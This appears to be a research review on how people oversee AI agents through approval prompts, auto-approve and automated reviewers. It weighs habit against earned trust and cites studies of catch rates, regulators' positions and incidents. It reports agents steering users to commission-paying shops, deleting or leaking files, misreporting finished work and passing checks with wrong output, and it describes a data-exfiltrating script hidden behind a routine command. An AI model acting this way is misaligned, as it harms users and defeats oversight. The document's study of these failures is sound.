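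The CMA worries that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". A company could build it to maximise sales or keep people engaged, and use what it knows about each person to steer them. Suppose the shop where the agent buys the leaving present pays the agent's maker a commission. The approval card shows the right gift at a price within the limit but leaves out a cheaper shop, so the woman can't see that option even though she reads every word before she approves.

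A strong reason not to treat user scrutiny as the main test is that it doesn't always protect people from a biased agent, and even careless users can do well with an honest one. The CMA holds businesses responsible for what their agents do, which puts the duty on the company that knows how the agent chooses. Eyal, by contrast, lets the designers of habit-forming products judge their own work. The CMA also considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests.

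Karen Croxson of the CMA put the case positively at an event described in *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, from the DRCF, a forum for UK digital regulators. She stressed that people will benefit from agents only if they trust the agents to act in their interests. The CMA and three other regulators in the forum followed up on 30 October 2026 with a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal agents.

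Campaigners go further and ask who should have to protect users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights group European Digital Rights, discusses how the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act treats addictive features such as autoplay and engagement streaks. The proposal would mostly require companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models.

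Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to defend themselves against features that companies design, test and profit from. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where confusing choices frustrated people and that frustration became an argument for weaker privacy rules. She leaves the proposal's rules on AI agents for separate analysis, but her objection also applies to permission settings. A user who can turn off auto-approve still has to know that it is on, understand what it covers and find the setting.

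Someone who cares only about the user's interests could favour having an agent's auto-approve on or off by default, depending on which prevents more harm. With it off, the user gets more prompts, and Anthropic thinks she will soon stop reading them. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a brief on agents' conflicts of interest, adds that it matters whether the developer, the organisation deploying the agent or the user decides how often the agent pauses for approval.

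A loyal agent can still make honest mistakes. The coding agent that tried to delete branches from a shared server wasn't serving anyone's commercial interest. The CMA lists errors as a separate risk, even for faithful agents. It also warns that sustained delegation may make people less able to notice errors unless the design includes clear limits, prompts and ways to override the agent. This is close to the position of Mitchell and colleagues, although the CMA presents it as a risk rather than an established research finding.

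### Oversight should not rest on individual users

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the most thorough criticism of relying on a human checker. It examines 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

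Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. An organization can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Giving people real discretion doesn't help much either, because they are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the advice of risk-assessment tools, but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Green acknowledges contrary evidence, including an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors.

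The second flaw follows from the first. If lawmakers believe that a human check makes an algorithm safe, agencies can adopt bad algorithms with a clear conscience, and the frontline official takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Adding human oversight would not be enough to justify using an algorithm that is too unreliable to use alone.

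In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) apply a similar argument to agents. Both this work and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which Passi co-wrote, hold that companies ask too much of users, but *The Oversight Fallacy* puts more weight on what users never had. To intervene in time, a user has to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and be able to control it. Passi and Singh find that companies mostly provide the means to intervene, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Without such an account, users may not be able to tell when to pause the agent, which makes a pause button little help.

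They illustrate this with fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's data and then average across the group. Instead, it used the data from a single fly for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

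Checking agents' work can take considerable effort. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking those messages would have meant reading 7,230 words. Passi and Singh also expect a very reliable agent to be harder to oversee in some ways than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and the remaining failures are harder to notice.

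Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a user in this situation, who can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If the agent buys the wrong present, the record will show that the woman clicked "Allow". Passi and Singh would keep her involved in oversight, but they want the companies that build agents to make the work easier to trace, and the organisations that deploy them to give people the time, training and authority to check it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a preprint on the EU's AI Act, also treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard but disputes the law's assumptions about human judgement and institutional responsibility.

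Neither body of evidence fits personal agents exactly. Green's officials used a score to help them judge strangers, while the woman knows what present she wanted and can recognise the wrong one. The fly example shows how an error can get past a check of the output, but not how often that happens. The method also matters more in science than in shopping, since she may not care how the agent found the gift if it's the right one at the right price.

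The remedies need adapting too. An employer can arrange training and a second reviewer, but someone using an agent at home has no organisation to do this, so more of the responsibility would have to fall on the agent's maker and on regulators. Green's demand for evidence is easier to apply. A company that counts approval prompts among its safeguards could be expected to show that users catch harmful actions when asked to approve them.

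### Where the positions conflict

Much of the dispute is about whether people check less out of habit or because the agent has earned their trust. A user who approves nearly everything might be doing either, and if the agent rarely makes mistakes, nearly all her approvals will be correct in both cases. Better evidence would be whether she checks more carefully when the stakes rise or the agent starts making mistakes. If she does, Anthropic's picture of users who learn when to step in looks right. If she doesn't, Mitchell and colleagues have good reason to worry, even about users who have had no trouble so far.

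The positions also depend on how many harmful actions users catch at approval prompts, and on whether software catches more. If users miss most of them, removing the prompts sacrifices little protection. That would equally support Anthropic's case for automated review and Green's case that nobody should have relied on the human check. But a low catch rate wouldn't show that people must always do badly, and Passi and Singh would ask whether the prompts gave users enough information to do better.

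The positions also differ on defaults. Anthropic and Cursor now start many users with an automated reviewer, while Domínguez de Olazábal would rather have companies ask users to opt in to features that work against them. The default matters a great deal if most people keep it and less if they soon change it to suit themselves, although a company could still make one choice much easier than the other.

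Mitchell and colleagues think that well-placed friction can keep people engaged, and Passi and Singh want deliberate stopping points where users can inspect and redirect the work. Anthropic and Cursor are more doubtful about prompts, at least frequent ones. Travel studies by Verplanken and colleagues partly support this doubt, since making people attend to their choices worked at first but the effect wore off. But those studies concerned repeated transport choices, and a rare prompt before an expensive purchase might hold attention much better than the fiftieth prompt of the day.

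Finally, it is unclear when persuasion becomes unlawful. The CMA's warning clearly covers an agent that misleads people into a worse deal. It is harder to apply to an honest agent whose approval button is so convenient that people stop reading what is above it. They may lose nothing for months, and then a mistake may end a friendship or expose a confidential document rather than lose them money. A regulator would have to decide whether such easy approval unfairly pressures consumers or gives them the convenience they asked for.

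## Whether users check less out of habit or out of earned trust

A user who delegates her inbox to an agent every morning used to open each draft before letting the agent send it. Three months later, she approves most of them from the preview. She may trust the drafts after two hundred good replies, or she may press "Allow" out of habit whenever an approval card appears. The agent's maker can't tell which from a log of her clicks.

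### What each explanation predicts

If she trusts the agent because of its record, how much she checks should depend on that record and on what she could lose. Reading a draft costs her some time, k. It is worth it when

p × d × L > k

Here p is the chance that the draft contains a fault, d is the chance that she would notice the fault if she read the draft, and L is the time she would lose if the fault went out. Suppose a bad reply takes an hour to put right, she notices half the faults in what she reads, and reading takes a minute. If one draft in ten has a fault, reading saves her three minutes on average, so she should read. If only one in fifty does, it saves her 36 seconds, so she shouldn't. By the same calculation, she should start reading again if the agent gets worse, or if today's reply is going to a lawyer instead of her tennis club.

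A user who approves an agent's drafts out of habit would keep approving them at the same pace even after noticing that they were getting worse. She might slow down if the approval card moved to a different part of the screen, even though that doesn't affect the quality of the drafts.

| What changes | If she trusts the agent's record | If she approves out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts making mistakes she can see | She checks more | She carries on much as before |
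| An action is costly or hard to undo | She checks more | She carries on, if the card looks the same |
| The card looks different but the agent is as good as ever | Little changes | She checks more for a while |
| She switches to a new agent with no record | She starts out careful | She carries on, if the new card resembles the old one |

Both explanations can apply to the same person at different times. A user may stop checking an agent's work because it has proved reliable, and still not check out of habit after it becomes unreliable. Evidence that people check less as an agent proves itself therefore doesn't establish whether habit or earned trust is the cause, because the two explanations differ most over what happens afterwards.

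Researchers who study automation use the word "complacency" for checking too little. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* explains that, under the usual definition, people are complacent only if they monitor a system less than some standard requires and failures result. A drop in checking therefore isn't complacency by itself, and researchers first have to work out how much checking the system warranted.

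Checking can be a habit too. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people who use chatbots verify answers routinely, whether or not they trust them. If the woman opens every attachment before it goes out, she may always have done that with her own emails.

### Four hundred code reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a decline in checking on GitHub, a site where developers share code. When someone submits a pull request, a reviewer can approve the proposed code, ask for changes, or just comment. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too, so there is a public record of how people respond to the agents' code.

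Yu and colleagues studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. When the researchers sorted the reviews into tenths by experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

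Reviewers also wrote less. Their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last, and words per review fell from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments, with a correlation of −0.556. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this probably reflects a growing backlog, since the figure includes the time a pull request spends waiting for someone to look at it.

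To find out whether reviewers were getting more lenient in general, the researchers gathered 11,415 reviews of pull requests that humans had written for the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for human work. By June, the rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about ten percentage points higher. The gap was wider in July, but the human rate for that month is based on only 207 reviews.

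Yu and colleagues conclude that the whole pattern fits "reflexive habituation under growing workload" better than well-founded trust alone, but they don't rule out that trust explains some of it.

#### Does the inference hold?

The comparison with human code makes it unlikely that reviewers had become lenient about everything. But better agents would produce the same gap. All four agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They write that rising approval would be rational if the code improved.

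The researchers did look for indirect signs of whether better agents explained the rise in approval. The typical agent pull request stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't approving more just because the changes had become smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality. The researchers also modelled each reviewer's record separately and found that approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done, and hardly at all with the calendar date. This is some evidence against better agents as the cause, since approval should then have risen with the date. However, a person's later reviews also have later dates, and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, which isn't much data for separating the effects of experience and date.

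Experience may also have made people better at using the agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research finding that humans who take part in agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. Someone who has learned to steer an agent well will get better code from it, so she has good reason to approve that code.

The argument for habituation relies heavily on the comments. Yu and colleagues reason that reviewers who merely trusted the agents would approve more often but inspect just as deeply. This seems doubtful, because earned trust is a reason to inspect an agent's work less, just as people count their change less carefully in a shop they know. Also, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to write in the comments, however closely she has read.

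Part of the link between approvals and comments may exist because the researchers measured approval as a share of all reviews. Suppose a pull request used to need three rounds of comments before someone approved it, and now needs one. The approval share rises from a quarter to a half and the number of comments falls, even if reviewers are as careful as before.

The results for each agent are also less uniform than the overall figure suggests.

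| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero, so the overall rise may mostly reflect people who reviewed Copilot's work. The other samples are small enough that a real rise could go undetected. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, Yu and colleagues found increases of roughly nine or ten points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests that the reviewers had changed and not just one company's product. But that comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the pairs with Cursor showed a decrease of about ten points.

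Other research on code review doesn't show a simple decline in care. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests are still less likely than human ones to get any review, but that the share that gets reviewed is rising. This makes it less plausible that developers in general are ceasing to check, though they may still be reading less closely, since a review can be cursory.

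Yu and colleagues suggest that the practical outcome is the same whether reviewers act out of habit or earned trust, because agents' code gets through with less scrutiny. That is true only while the agents stay good. If an agent's work gets worse, reviewers who approve out of habit may miss a decline that reviewers who trust the agent for its record should notice.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

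Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code contains some evidence that experienced users still pay attention. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 used it in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

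People who had merely stopped caring would presumably interrupt less. Anthropic suggests instead that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. A new user who approves each command by hand can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approve, interrupting is the only way left to stop the agent partway through. Auto-approval and interruptions should therefore rise together, as they did.

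For the same reason, more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. A new user who refuses a command at a prompt has intervened, but the refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often while intervening less overall.

The study also doesn't establish that users interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung, or was doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%), or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Some of the corrections probably stopped real mistakes, but the study has no count of the mistakes that nobody interrupted, so it can't show what share users caught. An interruption can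 also come too late, since an agent can delete a set of branches in a second or two.

Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people switching off prompts they had never wanted. The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually active. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so those users must have averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been keener on auto-approve from the start.

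Anthropic's internal figures fit earned trust better than habit, because people intervened less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, by contrast, Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One might expect the reverse if people watched more closely whenever more could go wrong. Anthropic points out that approving each step gets less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Complex tasks also aren't necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

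### What developers say about their own approvals

Developers describe both trust and habit when they talk about permission requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and after a while, the interviewee said, "I stopped caring". This sounds like habituation, although someone who has seen many similar requests turn out fine also has some evidence that the next one will. Almost as many respondents (31.8%) said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably.

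Far more of them said they respond to risk, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. If they do what they describe, habit alone can't explain their approvals, because people acting out of habit would check a request to delete files no more closely than a request to read one. The survey can't confirm that they do. Someone who clicks without reading may not realise it, and the answers are not fully consistent. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

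Some of the reasons people gave have little to do with habit or trust. One developer described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, and shipping it once a test worked. Several paid less attention inside a sandbox, where a mistake could do little damage. These people would probably check more if they had more time or worked outside the sandbox, so how little they check now is weak evidence of how they would react to a worse agent.

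Users can also give approval while having considerable doubts. In the survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee said they trusted the tool but "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the task. The warning matters most for permission systems that learn from past decisions. If the woman has approved forty emails in a row without reading them, such a system might treat this as a preference not to be asked and stop requesting approval for any email, including the one to her lawyer.

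### A response learned somewhere else

People can automatically approve a system's requests before they have any experience with it. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text people click through when installing software, the more readily users accepted it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made users less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and whether users opened the online help as signs of how much thought users gave the decision.

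Trust in the privacy tool's own record can't easily explain why the dialog's appearance mattered so much. The simpler explanation is that users had learned to accept licence agreements elsewhere and did the same when they saw a similar dialog. This is an inference, as Böhme and Köpsell say only that the habit "presumably" came from licence agreements. It is also possible that users had concluded, with some reason, that such terms rarely harm them.

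An agent's approval card is a short text with a prominent button, like a cookie banner or a phone app's request for camera access. If the habit of accepting those prompts carries over, a new user may press "Allow" on her first card, before the agent has done anything to earn her trust. The habit may carry over less strongly to agents, because "Buy this gift for £60" has a more obvious consequence than a page of legal terms.

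People sometimes trust an AI before it has earned that trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Participants tended to rely on it heavily from the first questions and cut back only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. A user who approves everything in her first week could likewise be trusting the agent by default, before she has formed a habit or seen a track record.

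### Lowering an agent's reliability without notice

Researchers could separate habit from trust by letting people get used to a good agent, making it worse without telling them, and seeing whether they start checking again. They have already run similar experiments with other kinds of automation.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which students identified ships with help from an automated adviser. In one experiment, the adviser was right 90% of the time for the first 40 ships. Its accuracy dropped to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, for the next 40, then returned to 90%. Nobody warned the students. After each ship, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the adviser was to be right next time. Across the experiments, such estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind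 the true accuracy and never fully caught up.

Drivers in partly automated cars reacted faster. *How Can I Trust You?* reports that they watched the driving more closely when the risk was high and immediately after the automation failed, then relaxed once it was working reliably again. This is almost exactly what we would expect if their trust was earned. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* found, by contrast, that the automation's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust didn't follow later changes in reliability, even though they saw feedback on their performance. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's advice suddenly got worse. Players' results dropped sharply, then partly recovered over the next ten trials.

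An experiment with an agent would need to let users discover its mistakes, because people can only react to failures they find out about. Jones and colleagues compared an adviser that was always right with one that was always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without the answers, the bad adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%. Similarly, if an agent writes to the wrong Sam and Sam never mentions it, the user has no reason to become more careful. If an experiment hid such mistakes, users wouldn't go back to checking, and it would be wrong to blame this on habit.

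Slow recovery isn't proof of habit either. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how someone might reasonably revise their estimate of an AI's reliability:

estimate = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's initial estimate, S is the number of observations that estimate counts as, and c and f are the numbers of successes and failures they have seen since. Suppose two users both start at 80% with S = 10. A newcomer who then sees five failures in ten tasks should lower her estimate to 65%. A user who saw 200 successes before the same ten tasks should still estimate about 97%. By this formula, she would be right to barely change how much she checks.

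The formula assumes that the agent's real reliability never changes, which is a poor assumption because companies often update their agents. A well-informed user would give recent results more weight, as the students with the ships did. Still, the example shows that a user who isn't acting out of habit can be slow to react because she is weighing a long good record.

The experiment should therefore measure what people believe as well as what they do. Participants might use an agent to answer routine email for several weeks, long enough for some to form a habit. The agent would then start making visible mistakes for half of them, chosen at random. The researchers would record whether participants opened each draft and how long they spent on it, and would occasionally ask how reliable they thought the agent was. A few drafts would be addressed to someone important, to show whether participants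 spent longer on those. After a week or two, the researchers would tell the affected group that the agent had got worse.

People who rely on the agent's record should check more as their estimates of its reliability fall, and at the latest when they hear the news. The clearest sign of habit would be a participant who says the agent is unreliable but keeps approving its drafts at the same speed. Another group could get a redesigned card while the agent stays the same. If they slowed down too, the old card had probably become a cue to approve.

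Asking people what they believe may also miss small changes in their beliefs. Biswas and colleagues analysed data from 240 participants who used AI help in three kinds of task, and found that 67.3% of reported estimates didn't change after feedback. They caution that this doesn't prove people were failing to learn, since participants may have rounded their answers or changed their minds too slightly to move the slider. A single unchanged answer would therefore mean little, and researchers would want several from each person. They would also have to count the good drafts that people rejected because, as Liu points out, someone who refuses all advice looks resilient when the advice is bad but loses the benefit when it is good.

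The researchers could use invented correspondence to avoid the harm that mistakes would do in real inboxes, though people might care less about invented messages. Companies that make agents could get a rougher answer from their own records by checking whether users opened more drafts, read more diffs or refused more actions in the weeks after an update that the company knows made an agent worse.

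## What user approval catches, compared with an automated reviewer

How much a user loses by checking less depends on how many faults she was catching before. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. This acceptance rate is the best-known figure on the subject, but it doesn't measure how many faults users catch.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because most requests may deserve approval. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only harmful actions would accept 99.9% of requests, almost the same as a user who accepts everything without reading it. Claude Code users refuse 30 to 70 requests in every thousand, presumably often because they want the agent to do something harmless in a different way.

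Automated reviewers also approve nearly every request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of test requests from the company's own work. By acceptance rate alone, it would look less careful than the users it replaces.

A better measure is the catch rate, the share of faulty or harmful actions that a reviewer notices and stops. To measure it, researchers must know which actions are harmful, so most plant the harmful ones themselves.

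### Dangerous requests planted among ordinary ones

For Anthropic's test of approval prompts, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts.

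The reviewer wrongly allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. A developer whose own files are at risk may well read more carefully. On the other hand, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than most mistakes agents make.

People did much better in a browser game where they approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that wipes the disk, but 35% of those that read files outside the agent's job, such as stored passwords for a cloud service.

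The command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

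Players also refused many safe commands. For example, 45% refused a routine command that clears old build files. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A reviewer can catch every threat by refusing everything, so a catch rate means little without the false-block rate, the share of safe actions that the reviewer stops.

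The game probably overstates how well people catch threats in practice. About a third of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested, so they had far more reason for suspicion than a developer at work. But the time limit may have made them do worse by rushing them.

Both of these tests involve commands that take some skill to read. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry on errands closer to the leaving present. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the errands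 required.

Approving some of the overreach may not have been a mistake. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of these participants allowed it. Excluding the call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach. Someone who let the agent buy travel insurance may have wanted it. Plain descriptions may also have helped participants, since "buy a $25 lounge pass" is much easier to judge than a shell command.

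### Faults in finished work

A user who has stopped reading prompts can still review the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the checks that came with the task, and in two it passed those checks despite a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

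Participants resolved 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they resolved 51.4% in the second round. For 79% of the missed defects with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants went beyond the required checks, but in only 35 did this produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 cases with revealing evidence, participants failed to recognise what it meant.

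Self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the groups had only six and seven people. How often participants used agents made no clear difference to the share they resolved.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants resolved 50% of hidden defects (12 of 24) that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 9.1% (1 of 11) when there was one correct task in between. This may mean that a visible failure makes people careful for only one task, but the second figure comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. Across the whole study, participants did about as well on hidden defects before a visible failure as after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

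People also miss faults in work that needs no programming. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping basket and believed it, though the basket held only two. These results combine the agent's mistakes with the users' failure to notice them, so they don't measure how often users catch errors. But they fit the argument by Mitchell and colleagues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone.

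### Why rare harms are easier to miss

Harmful actions were much more common in most of these tests than in ordinary use. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent inside the company, the automated reviewer denied seven. Some of those seven may have been harmless, and the reviewer may have approved some harmful actions, but harmful actions were probably rare.

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Wolfe and colleagues found that cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers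 can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

Users miss rare dangerous prompts partly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering accounts for most misses of rare targets. Even attentive users have less reason to read each prompt closely if hardly any are dangerous.

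Applying the prevalence effect to approval prompts is an inference, because reading a command is different from spotting a shape. But an approval prompt waits for the user, much as a medical image waits for a radiologist. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, unlike the brief signals in older vigilance experiments. A user can therefore miss a danger even though she had all the time she needed.

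Reliable automation can add to the problem when people have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers handle several flight tasks in a simulator while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for faults. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability missed more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. This complacency did not appear when watching the gauges was their only task. A developer who answers prompts while writing something else is in the harder situation of having several tasks, as is someone who approves an agent's purchases between meetings.

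The user studies fit the prevalence effect loosely. People caught around 60% to 67% of bad actions when more than a third of the actions were bad, but 13.6% when a session contained only one bad action. The tasks and participants also differed in many other ways, so prevalence may explain only part of the gap. Still, catch rates from tests with many bad actions probably overstate how much users would catch in ordinary use.

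### Reports of real damage

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone suffered actual harm, such as an erased drive or a leaked password. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused damage. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved permanent loss.

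Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 reports the agent was running on auto-approve, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A few reports involved both. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, which the user can't see from the prompt.

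More of the reports involved a mistake by the model (168) or a weakness in the software around it (218), and a report could have several causes. Auto-approve therefore often removed a last chance for the user to stop something that had already gone wrong. The study can't show how often users would have stopped it.

Public reports also can't show that auto-approve is more dangerous than approving by hand, because nobody writes one about a session where nothing went wrong. Users on auto-approve may also let their agents do much more. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an agent label the full set, then reviewed its labels, so some of the counts may be slightly off.

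Anthropic compared manual approval with its automated reviewer, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This is better evidence than a test with invented commands, since the users were doing their own work. But people chose which mode to use, and those who chose the reviewer may have had different tasks or better habits. Another limitation is that a model graded how serious each harm was.

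### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer typically checks each proposed action against the user's request and a policy that describes what to block, such as permanently deleting data, sending it to an outsider or switching off a security check. The reviewer has to decide whether the action falls into one of these categories and, if so, whether the user authorised it.

Simpler safeguards usually handle most actions before they reach an automated reviewer. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

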